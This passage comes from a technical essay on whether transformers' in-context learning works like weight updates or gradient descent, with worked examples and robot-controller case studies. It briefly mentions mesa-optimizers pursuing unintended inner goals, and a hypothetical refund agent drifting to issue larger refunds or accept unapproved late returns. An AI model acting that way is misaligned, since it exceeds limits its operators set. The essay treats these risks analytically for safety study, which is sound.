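The same paper gives general conditions for a patch to exist. The layer's weights must be able to compensate for any change in its input and produce any required change in its output. These conditions hold for most common designs, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They can fail in a block that rescales its output to a fixed size without a trainable multiplier, though Goldwaser and colleagues say no real model is built this way.

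### Useless contexts have patches too

The derivation doesn't require the context to be informative. Suppose the context in the example were a meaningless token with the value (1, −6). The attention output would be (1, −3), and the formula would give Δ*W* = [[0, 0], [−6, 0]], which reproduces the token's effect just as exactly. The derivation also works for any *W*, including the random weights of an untrained model. Dherin and colleagues point out that one could even replace attention with a recurrent network, an older way to carry information along a sequence.

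The existence of a patch doesn't show that a model has learned anything from its context. One of Goldwaser and colleagues' prompts asked for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter "e". The original model ignored the constraint, and the patched model, with patches in place of the instruction, reproduced the original's output probabilities almost exactly.

This limits the larger claim in *Learning without training*, that implicit weight updates may be the reason language models can learn in context. The theorem describes the effect of every context in the same form, so it can't explain why three approved exceptions might change a refund agent's behavior while three messages about the weather would not. The difference depends on what training has taught the attention layers to pick out and what the feedforward layers do with it. Dherin and colleagues also write the updates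 as steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, but this doesn't show that the model is optimizing anything useful. Goldwaser and colleagues similarly note that a proof that the weights could absorb a context doesn't imply that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

### One context, many patches

The formula for Δ*W* contains *A*(*x*), so it depends on the current token as well as the context. The table continues the example with two more tokens. The context still contains one token with the value (1, 2), and both tokens still get equal weight. The third column shows the result that the patched weights should reproduce.

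| *A*(*x*) | *A*(*C*, *x*) | *W* *A*(*C*, *x*) | With the first token's patch | With one patch for the first two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 3) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (1.5, 5) |

The first token's patch gives the wrong result for the second token. A single patch, [[0, 0.5], [2, 1]], works for both, because a matrix with two columns can meet two such requirements at once. This patch fails on the third token. Larger matrices can fit more tokens, but a model processing ordinary text soon encounters more than any one matrix can fit exactly.

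With a different kind of attention, one change of weights does work for every input. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies linear attention, which skips the step that makes the attention weights positive and forces them to add up to one. The output is the current token's query multiplied by a sum of key-value products, one for each token so far. The context's terms in that sum don't depend on later tokens, so one can add them up in advance and store them as a constant matrix.

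The model's existing attention weights can't incorporate this matrix because they are multiplied by the new input, while the context contributes to the sum even when that input is zero. So Chen and colleagues add new parameters, which make the model about 1% larger. For ordinary attention, the conversion is only approximate, although in their experiments GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, still kept some information from the context.

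Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this impossibility result, since they absorb the context exactly into the weights without adding parameters. But the two results are about different tasks, because Chen and colleagues require a single weight change that works for every input, while Dherin and colleagues allow a different one for each input.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) try to replace a context with a single approximate patch in ordinary models. They collect the individual patches for a set of example inputs and compute the one vector and one matrix per layer that fit them best. They then remove the instruction from the prompt and run the patched model. For Gemma 3 1B, the percentage of correct answers depends heavily on the task.

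| Task | With the instruction | With one patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a few numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Look up an entry in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

Mazzawi and colleagues call the translation and capitals results highly comparable to full prompting, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 79.0% to 47.6%. They also report that dictionary lookups got much worse when the questions were formatted differently from those used to compute the patch. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a single learned vector that recovers most of the original prompt's performance. Names and keywords contribute more to the vector than words like "the".

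### What each model can claim

A supporter of the fixed-law model can point out that the patched weights are a fixed function of the context and the current input, and that computing them requires running the frozen model on the full context. The theorem also doesn't supply weights for the shifting law *gₜ*, because that law has to accept any request that might arrive at step *t*, while Δ*W* exists only once the input is known. When the refund agent answers the fourth customer, every token needs its own set of patches. If each set counts as a new control law, the agent has dozens of laws in a single reply, which isn't what people at the shop would mean by a change in its rule.

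A supporter of the shifting-law model can reply that the theorem undermines a common argument for treating the agent as unchanging. Some edit to the weights would have had the same effect on the next token as the morning's approvals, so the weights being unedited is no evidence that the agent will respond to a $140 request as it did at opening time. (The theorem doesn't prove that a context can imitate every possible edit.) Goldwaser and colleagues also lean toward this reading, and describe a model that "effectively reconfigures its functional form for each successive prediction".

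Both sides can make a clearer case with linear attention. The stored matrix is a single parameter change that applies to every later request, as the shifting-law model would suggest. But a fixed rule updates the matrix by adding one term per token, so the matrix can equally well count as controller state, like the gains in the motor example.

For ordinary attention, how well a single patch works roughly measures how useful the shifting-law model is. If one patch reproduced the refund agent's decisions across many different requests, "the limit is now $150" would be a good summary of what the morning's approvals had done. If every new kind of request needed a different patch, an analyst would do better to consider the whole context. In Mazzawi and colleagues' tests, the arithmetic results resemble the first case and the capitals result resembles the second, but those tasks are much simpler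 than deciding when to escalate a refund.

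## Experiments on whether in-context learning is optimization

The proofs assign a change of weights to every context, even a meaningless one, so they don't show what a trained model does with useful examples in its prompt. The model might fit a small internal model to the examples, much as training fits a model to data. Or it might use the examples to recognize a task it saw in training. Researchers proposed both accounts between 2021 and 2023 and tested them mostly on small models and simple problems. Papers from 2025 and 2026 treat the two less as competing explanations, because the same kind of model can do either, depending on its training.

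### One layer, one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in steps that reduce its error on a set of examples. The simplest case is a model with one parameter, a slope *w*, which predicts *y* = *wx*. One step changes the slope by

Δ*w* = *s* × Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *wxᵢ*)*xᵢ*

where *s* is the step size and the sum runs over the examples. The part in brackets is the model's error on one example, so an example that the model already predicts correctly has no effect.

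Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope starts at zero and the step size is 0.2. The first example contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the second 4 × 2 = 8. The slope becomes 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction at *x* = 3 is 6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that a single attention layer can do the same calculation. They used linear attention and chose the layer's frozen weights by hand. Each example is one token, with the input *x* as its key and the output *y* as its value. (The published version stores the value with a minus sign and reverses it at the end.) The query is the new input, 3. The layer multiplies the query by the keys 1 and 2 to get 3 and 6, then multiplies these by the values 2 and 4 to get 6 and 24. It adds these and scales the total by 0.2, so the output is 6.

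The layer does the same multiplications as gradient descent in a different order. It doesn't need to compute the slope of 2 explicitly, but that slope equals 0.2 times the sum of the key-value products, and linear attention can store this kind of sum as a parameter.

Suppose there is a third example, (1, −1), which doesn't fit the pattern. In gradient descent it contributes −1, so the slope becomes 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the prediction becomes 5.4. In the attention layer it adds 3 × −1 = −3 to the total of 30, and the prediction is again 0.2 × 27 = 5.4. The prediction changed because of the added example, while the layer's weights and the query stayed the same.

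The layer also replaces the output in each example token with the error that remains, here 0.2, 0.4 and −2.8. A second layer with the same weights can use these errors to take a second step. This step changes the slope by 0.2 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 − 2.8 × 1) = −0.36, to 1.44. With more layers, the slope approaches 1.5, which has the smallest total squared error on the three examples.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, worked out hand-built weights for ordinary transformers in parallel. Their first design does gradient descent one example at a time. The second does ridge regression, which looks for the slope with the smallest squared error but adds a penalty for large slopes. These methods give different answers to the same three-example prompt:

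| Method | Slope | Prediction at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.44 | 4.32 |
| Least squares | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 1.29 | 3.86 |

A researcher can therefore compare a trained model's predictions with each method and see which comes closest.

### What training finds

A hand-built layer shows only what attention can compute, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems to find out what training produces. Each prompt had ten examples, whose inputs were lists of ten numbers, and the layer had to predict the output for a new input. Nothing in the training specified that the layer should use gradient descent.

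The trained layer's predictions closely matched one step of gradient descent with the best available step size, and so did the slopes those predictions implied. Since different calculations can give the same answers, the researchers also compared the layer's weights with the hand-built ones. After a simple rescaling, the match was visible by eye, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse at the same rate. They also improved together when the researchers applied the same layer 50 times in a row, with a damping factor to prevent overshooting.

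Theorists later explained why training a single layer leads it to perform one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that this is optimal for a single layer of linear attention. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn and colleagues proved a similar result for preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the step differently in different directions. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they also showed that each layer in a stack can perform one such step.

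The match with plain gradient descent got worse as the models got deeper. Von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer models outperformed five steps of gradient descent. A variant that also transforms the inputs between steps matched them almost perfectly, but only after the researchers tuned two numbers for each layer. Averaging the weights no longer worked. The agreement was also weaker with ordinary attention, the kind most language models use. Each example arrived as a single token, whereas in real text inputs and outputs occupy separate tokens. A two-layer model could handle separate tokens by using its first layer to copy each output next to its input and its second layer to take the gradient step. It matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, and took ten times as long to train.

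Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of many sizes on regression problems with eight-number inputs. One-layer models most closely resembled a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the largest models behaved like ridge regression with the statistically optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

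Their evidence about how the models reach these answers is more tentative. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to read quantities out of a transformer's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. From around layer 7, the probe could recover an intermediate quantity that both gradient descent and ridge regression use, and from around layer 12 it could recover the least-squares slopes. It did much worse on a control model whose task never changed. The slopes were stored in a more complicated form than in the hand-built designs. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information it recovers, but the transformer may not use that information in the way the probe suggests.

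### Mesa-optimization

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained models mesa-optimizers, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned model that is itself an optimizer. The outer optimization process is ordinary training, which adjusts the transformer's weights over many problems until its predictions are good. Each time the transformer reads a prompt, the inner process adjusts an implied slope to fit that prompt's examples.

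Each process also has its own objective. The outer objective is to predict the answer to the new input, and the inner objective is to reduce the error on the examples in the prompt. Reducing that error helps with the prediction only if the examples are representative. The bad example (1, −1) lowers the prediction from 6 to 5.4 because the layer fits whatever examples the prompt contains. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about a more serious mismatch, in which a capable model pursues an inner goal that its developers didn't intend. An attention layer that fits a line to ten points is far from that, because it has no plans and its inner objective lasts for only one prompt.

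Von Oswald and colleagues proposed the broader hypothesis that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence generally leads to in-context learning by gradient-based optimization. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) pursued the same idea. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that their findings probably explain a limited part of a complex process.

### The rival account: recognizing a task

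*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A prompt with several examples of one task resembles such a document, so the model infers the concept the examples share and continues accordingly. Bayesian inference does this by raising the probability of the candidate concepts that predicted the examples well.

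"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" reports experiments on an artificial dataset in which every document had a hidden concept. Transformers learned in context on it, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network that normally has no attention layers. An explanation that depends on the arithmetic of attention can't easily account for the LSTM result.

The slope example shows how task recognition differs from optimization. Suppose a model was trained on only two tasks, with slopes of 2 and −1, which appeared equally often and had random noise of variance 1 in the outputs. After the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope is almost certainly 2, and the model predicts 6 at *x* = 3. The third example, (1, −1), fits the slope of −1 perfectly, but over all three examples the slope of 2 has a total squared error of 9 and the slope of −1 has 45, so the slope of 2 is still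 about 66 million times more probable. The prediction therefore stays at 6, whereas a gradient step would have moved it to 5.4.

The same model might then be given two examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2), from a new task with a slope of 1. A gradient step of size 0.2 finds the slope exactly and predicts 3 at x = 3. The Bayesian model allows only slopes of 2 and −1. The slope of 2 fits better, so it predicts just under 6, and more examples only increase its confidence in that slope. It resists a single bad example for the same reason, because it can't learn a slope outside its list.

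### How many tasks the model trained on

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this difference as a test. They trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks, each with its own eight slopes, and varied the number of tasks from a handful to about a million. They compared each model with two ideal methods. The first is a Bayesian method that considers only the training tasks, like the two-slope model. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal if any combination of slopes is possible.

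With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian with a list, doing very well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression and began to solve problems it had never seen. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks depended on how many tasks there were. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra examples made the model behave more like the Bayesian with a list. Above the threshold, they made it behave more like ridge regression, even though using the list would have given a lower training error.

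So training doesn't always produce the method that best fits the training data. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favors the general solution once there are many tasks, but didn't identify it. The threshold was lower for a smaller model. It rose only in proportion to the number of slopes in a task, from about 16,000 tasks with eight slopes to about 65,000 with 32, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

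Ridge regression is also Bayesian inference, with a starting belief that covers every possible slope instead of a list. The model above the threshold is therefore "non-Bayesian", the term in the title, only in the sense that its starting belief doesn't match the tasks it trained on. The experiment compared the models' predictions but didn't examine how the models computed them, so it can't show whether a model above the threshold runs gradient descent.

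### Large pretrained models

Developers pretrain language models on huge collections of text, not on a stream of regression problems. Whether these models optimize in context is therefore a separate question from whether a transformer trained specifically on such problems does.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models learn in context by gradient descent. Their derivation replaces ordinary attention with linear attention, so the examples in a prompt contribute a sum of products that acts like an addition to a weight matrix. A gradient descent update is also a sum of products, of errors and inputs, so they describe the values that attention computes from the examples as gradients. But the derivation doesn't show that those values are the gradient of any error. Such a sum exists for any prompt, useful or not, as do the rank-one updates in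 the later proofs.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. They gave two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, up to 32 examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a movie review is positive. In one condition they put the examples in the prompt. In the other they fine-tuned the model on the examples, changing some of its weights by gradient descent, and then asked the questions without examples in the prompt. The table shows the results for the smaller model, in percent. The last column covers the questions that the model got wrong without help but right after fine-tuning, and gives the share that it also got right with examples in the prompt.

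| Dataset | No examples | Fine-tuned | Examples in prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five grades) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| MR (movie reviews) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| CB (inference) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

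Dai and colleagues read the overlap, which averages 86%, as a sign that the two methods behave alike. Much of it could arise because prompting worked better. On SST2, the model got 29.5% of the questions wrong without examples and 7.3% wrong with them. Prompting therefore fixed at least 75% of the questions the model had originally missed, regardless of which ones fine-tuning fixed. The two methods also differed in accuracy on SST2, where prompting gained 22 points and fine-tuning gained 3.

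They also used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare how prompting and fine-tuning changed the outputs of the attention layers. The average was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes. So prompting and fine-tuning change the model in somewhat similar but mostly different ways.

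Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued against equating in-context learning with gradient descent. They distinguished two claims that earlier papers had tended to blur: that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a prompt, and that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The regression experiments support the first claim, but Shen and colleagues argue that they provide little evidence for the second.

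Some of their objections concern the hand-built weights. Von Oswald and colleagues' design averages the error over the examples, so the scaling factor of 0.2 is an overall step of 0.4 divided by two examples. With three examples the factor should fall to 0.133, but it stays at 0.2 because the layer's weights are frozen. The layer is then still doing gradient descent on the total error, as in the worked example, but it will overshoot on long prompts. Ten copies of the example (1, 2) would give a slope of 4 and a prediction of 12 at *x* = 3, twice the right answer. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly used a fixed number of examples, which avoids the problem.

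Another objection is that more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the hand-built matrices would be zero in a language model the size of Meta's LLaMA, while LLaMA's real matrices are much less sparse. This is less convincing, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that many other weights do the same calculation.

Shen and colleagues' main argument is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while standard gradient descent does not. Standard gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before it updates the weights, so their order makes no difference. The order of examples in a prompt does affect a language model's answers, often strongly. Any method equivalent to in-context learning would have to be just as sensitive to order.

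This rules out gradient descent on the whole batch, but not gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time, as in Akyürek and colleagues' design. With a step size of 0.2, the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, −1) in that order give a slope of 1.14, and moving (1, −1) to the front changes the slope to 1.65. Shen and colleagues tested this version too. They measured how much the output of LLaMA 7B varied over ten orderings of eight examples, and found that prompting was significantly more sensitive to order than two one-at-a-time versions of gradient descent.

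They also compared the ten most probable next tokens instead of just the answers. On four datasets, they gave LLaMA 7B between one and eight examples, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the list of tokens less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than in-context learning. On AGNews, it reached an accuracy of 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

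Fine-tuned models that differed only in step size or training time also had little overlap with each other, so the comparison had no single "gradient descent" result for in-context learning to match. Shen and colleagues ran 200 passes over the examples, which encourages overfitting, while Dai and colleagues ran one pass and kept the step size that worked best. A mesa-optimizer would adjust some small model hidden inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried two guesses at where it might be, the value weights of a middle layer and of a deep one, and acknowledged that they couldn't search all the possibilities. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

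The Bayesian account has trouble with large models too. If a Bayesian treats the examples as interchangeable, their order shouldn't affect its predictions either. (Xie and colleagues' artificial data did produce sensitivity to order, so their version of the account doesn't need interchangeable examples.) *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a study from the same year that used another test, based on the martingale property. Suppose a Bayesian thinks there is a 70% chance that a supervisor will approve the next refund. If it generates the next decision from its own prediction and adds it to the data, its estimate may go up or down, but the average over the possible decisions must still be 70%, because it has learned nothing new. The study found that language models violate this property, which matters for an agent because its context contains a lot of text that it wrote itself.

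### Conclusions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on small models mostly studies when each account applies rather than which one is right. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) summarizes a line of research, including *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), that fits a transformer's behavior with a weighted mixture of two predictors, one that has memorized the training tasks and one that generalizes to new ones. The weights shift with task diversity and training length.

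*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* adds a mathematical model in which documents come from a set of hidden topics. If there are enough topics, the in-context solution appears first and later gives way to a specialized one. It lasts longer when there are more topics. Raventós and colleagues had already seen something similar below their threshold, where models first approached ridge regression and later moved back to using the list of known tasks. The same model could therefore learn from a prompt in different ways at different points in training.

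*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the optimization account to transformers with ordinary attention, as in real models. It proposes that they may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, in which an example's influence depends on how similar it is to the new input. But Dherin and colleagues still called implicit gradient descent a "prominent hypothesis" in 2025, and noted that tests on standard transformers had largely used prompts made of input-output pairs. The refund agent's context contains customer messages, tool results and the agent's own decisions, few of which form clear input-output pairs.

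*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) provides the most direct comparison with real gradient descent on current models, by letting models update their weights by gradient descent while they read a document. Models with ordinary attention reduced their prediction error by 5–20%, and did better than the same models with the whole document in context. If in-context learning did everything that gradient descent does, the extra steps should have added much less. Hybrid models, which use linear attention in some layers, improved by less than 1%. The paper's explanation is that their recurrent state, a running summary of the text, already does the adapting. That is consistent with the hand-built construction, which also relies on linear attention, though a small gain is only indirect evidence of what the state computes.

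The same paper shows that a context and a weight update can hold different things. The updated weights didn't help the models retrieve any information on eight benchmarks. When the researchers tried to write facts into the weights in the same way, the models picked up the format of the text and got worse at reasoning. Training a small set of added weights on the behavior that followed from a conclusion worked better, and it matched the performance of models that had the conclusion in context.

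### An adjusting agent and a recognizing agent

If the refund agent optimizes over its context, it looks like an adaptive controller. The supervisor's decisions are the measurements, the implied limit is the gain, and the gradient step is the adjustment rule that the outer loop applies. The shifting-law model describes this naturally. One can still call the whole system a fixed law, because the frozen weights contain the adjustment rule.

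If the agent recognizes tasks instead, it looks more like Ortega and Braun's controller, which has ready-made modes. The natural description is then the fixed-law model, with the task's identity as a hidden state that the agent estimates. An analyst using STPA would probably look for the cause of a bad refund in the process model, where the agent may have a false belief about what kind of shop this is. If the agent is optimizing, the analyst has at least as much reason to look in the control algorithm.

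The two kinds of agent could also fail differently. In an optimizing agent, every approval moves the limit a little, even a mistaken one, and the limit can end up at a value that appears nowhere in its training or instructions. A recognizing agent might ignore one mistaken approval and then switch abruptly to another mode after a third. The switch might also change other behavior. For example, an agent that infers it works for a lenient shop could start accepting late returns, although nobody has approved one.

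These differences suggest a test that doesn't require settling how attention works. The shop could feed the agent histories with one, two, three or more approved exceptions of various sizes and record the largest refund it issues after each. It could also check whether the agent's handling of late returns changes. A refund limit that varies with the approved amounts would point to adjustment, while a jump to the same limit regardless of the amounts would point to recognition. Raventós and colleagues' results give little basis for predicting which the shop would see. They note that it isn't clear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, let alone count them.

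## Robot controllers that adapt with frozen weights

Changes in a control law are easier to measure in a robot controller than in a refund agent, which has a long context and makes few decisions. Researchers can time a robot's movements, change its body or surroundings, and watch how long it takes to recover. Several robot controllers trained with a method that dates from 2016 also adapt while their weights stay frozen.

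### Training a network to learn

These controllers are recurrent neural networks. At each step, a recurrent network combines its new measurements *oₜ* and its previous action *aₜ₋₁* with a list of numbers called the hidden state, and then chooses an action:

*hₜ* = *U*(*hₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*, *aₜ₋₁*) and *aₜ* = *π*(*hₜ*)

The frozen weights determine *U* and *π*. The hidden state *h* serves the same purpose as the refund agent's context, but it never gets longer.

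*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described how to train such a network to adapt. One of their test problems was a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. At each pull, the network receives its last choice and the resulting reward as inputs. After a fixed number of pulls, the researchers erase the hidden state and bring in a new row. Over many rows, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The weights can't store which machine is best, because that differs from row to row. Training therefore favors weights that make the network try several machines, record the results in its hidden state and settle on a good one.

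With ten slot machines and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network won 83.5 times on average. Random play won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a method optimal for a closely related problem, won 82.8 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins index won 463.7 times. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the training, not the size of the hidden state.

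Duan and colleagues also trained a network to find a target in a maze, with two attempts at each maze. The network kept its hidden state between attempts. In small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. Sometimes it failed to use what it had found and searched the maze again.

Wang and colleagues called the trained policy of such a network "fixed" because its weights were frozen, but they also wrote that the network's activity carries out a second learning procedure, separate from the one that trained it. When they left out the reward input, the network did no better than chance, so this second procedure depends on feedback. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that one can still separate the slow learning from the fast in theory, although a single network does both.

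### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) applied this method to a five-fingered robot hand. They trained a recurrent network entirely in simulation and then ran it on the real hand. Existing software worked out which moves would solve the cube, so the network only had to carry them out. Each move was either a 90-degree rotation of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top.

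Training started in one simulation matched to measurements of the real robot. An algorithm then varied the cube's size, friction, gravity and many other properties. It widened a property's range when the network did well at the edge of that range and narrowed it when the network did badly. Akkaya and colleagues reasoned that a network with limited capacity could not memorize a separate solution for every simulation, so it would have to learn about each one as it went along. Raventós and colleagues later saw a similar effect of task diversity in transformers.

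On the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors, the best network completed a full scramble of 43 moves in two of ten attempts and at least half of the moves in six. With cameras alone, it never completed a full scramble.

Akkaya and colleagues tested adaptation in simulation, where they could run 10,000 attempts at 50 flips in a row. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4. The averages include only attempts that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest simulations would drop out early and a network that learned nothing would seem to get faster. The researchers then interfered in three ways after the 10th and 30th flips.

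- **They erased the hidden state.** The next flip took longer, and then the time fell again. The increase was much smaller than the extra time on the very first flip, and the hand almost never failed.
- **They changed the physics and kept the hidden state.** Flips again took longer and then sped up, but this time the hand failed more often than after a memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues think that it made movements suited to the old physics.
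- **They disabled a randomly chosen joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. The hand never quite caught up with one that had started with a disabled joint, and even that hand never matched an intact one.

The effect of changing the physics suggests that an out-of-date memory can be worse than an empty one. But the two tests differed in more than memory, because the hand with the erased memory was still in familiar physics. Akkaya and colleagues would have needed to change the physics and erase the memory together to find out how much of the harm came from the old memory.

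They offered two explanations for the disabled-joint result. The hidden state may have "locked in" information from the intact hand and become harder to change, or the hand that started with a disabled joint may have had ten more flips to adapt to it. Erasing the memory when the joint failed would help tell these apart. If old information was the problem, the hand should recover faster with the reset than without it.

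The researchers also trained a probe to read properties of the simulation from the hidden state. At the start, it barely beat chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but its accuracy rose above 80% as the hand handled the cube. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces. The size estimate stayed rough, and when the probe had to choose among eight size ranges, its remaining uncertainty was equivalent to about four equally likely ranges. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the network stores only as much as it needs to act well.

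On the real robot, the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a rotation for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that the hidden state lost information about flips while the cube barely moved for several seconds, though they did not measure this. The adaptive motor controller has a similar problem when the commanded speed never changes.

### One controller for ten aircraft

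A more recent controller flies quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. Engineers usually retune a quadrotor's controller after a change as small as a new type of propeller. A single controller without memory could fly many different aircraft, but it would have to fly them all cautiously because it couldn't distinguish a powerful one from a weak one. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built a controller that infers what kind of aircraft it is flying. It has only 2,084 weights and a hidden state of 16 numbers, and it runs on the small processors the aircraft already carry.

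They first tried to train one recurrent network by reinforcement learning, as in RL², but saw no sign that it would succeed. They then generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes and motors, and trained a separate "teacher" network to fly each one. Finally, they trained a single "student" network to reproduce the teachers' motor commands from its own measurements and past actions, without any information about which aircraft it was flying. Two teachers might give different commands in the same position, so the student can match both only if it infers which aircraft it is flying from how that aircraft responds.

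Eschmann and colleagues give a simplified example. If a motor command of 1 produces an acceleration of 1 and a command of 2 produces an acceleration of 4, thrust grows with the square of the command, so the controller should send 3 to accelerate at 9. If thrust grew in proportion to the command, the controller would have to send 9. The weights are the same in both cases, and the commands differ because the recorded responses differ.

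A simple linear formula could estimate an aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers, explaining about 95% of the variation between simulated aircraft. The estimate quickly reached roughly the right value and then improved. Nobody had trained the network to store this ratio. If the network uses the ratio in that form, it resembles one of Åström's indirect adaptive controllers.

The student flew ten real quadrotors, from a 32-gram model to one that weighed 2.4 kilograms with its load. Eschmann and colleagues report that it adapts within milliseconds. In one test, a pilot flew a quadrotor at 4.5 meters per second, then switched to the student in midair with an empty hidden state, and the student brought the aircraft under control. It also recovered from a blow that tipped an aircraft past 90 degrees, and it flew with mismatched propellers, which were absent from its training. The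 training sequences lasted only five seconds, but the researchers saw no decline in flights of several minutes, which ended when the batteries ran out.

This flexibility slightly reduced precision. On a fast figure-eight, the student's typical error was 0.19 meters, compared with 0.17 meters for a network trained only for that aircraft.

The failures are more useful for a hazard analysis. Some of the aircraft bobbed slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspect a delay in the velocity measurements, because the student relies on changes in velocity to judge the effect of its commands. Delaying these measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation also produced the bobbing. In STPA terms this is late feedback, which would distort the controller's information about the aircraft's motion and its estimate of how the aircraft responds to commands.

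The student also had a large altitude error on a simulated quadrotor whose thrust was about 12 times its weight. The training aircraft had thrust of at most 5 times their weight, and when the researchers capped the quadrotor's thrust at that ratio, the student flew it very well. Training on a wide range of aircraft doesn't guarantee adaptation beyond that range, though the result with mismatched propellers shows that the boundary isn't strict.

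### What a memory reset can show

Resetting the robot hand's hidden state made the hand slower, even though the weights and physics stayed the same. At least part of its speed must therefore have come from the hidden state, which is good evidence that some of its adaptation was stored there.

The first flip was slow partly because the cube started in a random position, and by the tenth flip the hand had a better grip. Comparing only these two flips would therefore overstate how much the controller had learned. A reset erases the memory but leaves the grip, so the size of the slowdown that follows helps separate learning from the improved grip.

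Resetting the controller doesn't show which of the fixed-law and shifting-law models is right, because both predict the same slowdown. In the fixed-law model, a reset returns the state to its starting value and leaves *U* and *π* unchanged, while in the shifting-law model it restores the law that the controller had at the start. The motor controller with two moving gains can also be reset, by setting the gains to zero, and engineers would still call it adaptive.

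A reset test separates changes in the hidden state from changes in the weights. If engineers had retrained the hand between flips, erasing its hidden state would not have undone the training, but restoring a backup of the weights would have. The result of a reset therefore depends on what the tester erases, and that choice is complicated for a controller with several kinds of memory.

### Two frozen models and a set of notes

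*RoboDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that combines a robot policy, which proposes movements for two arms, with an AI agent called the Doctor, which can see camera images and use tools. Both models have frozen weights. The system stores what it learns in written records outside the models, and the Doctor consults these records in later attempts at the same task.

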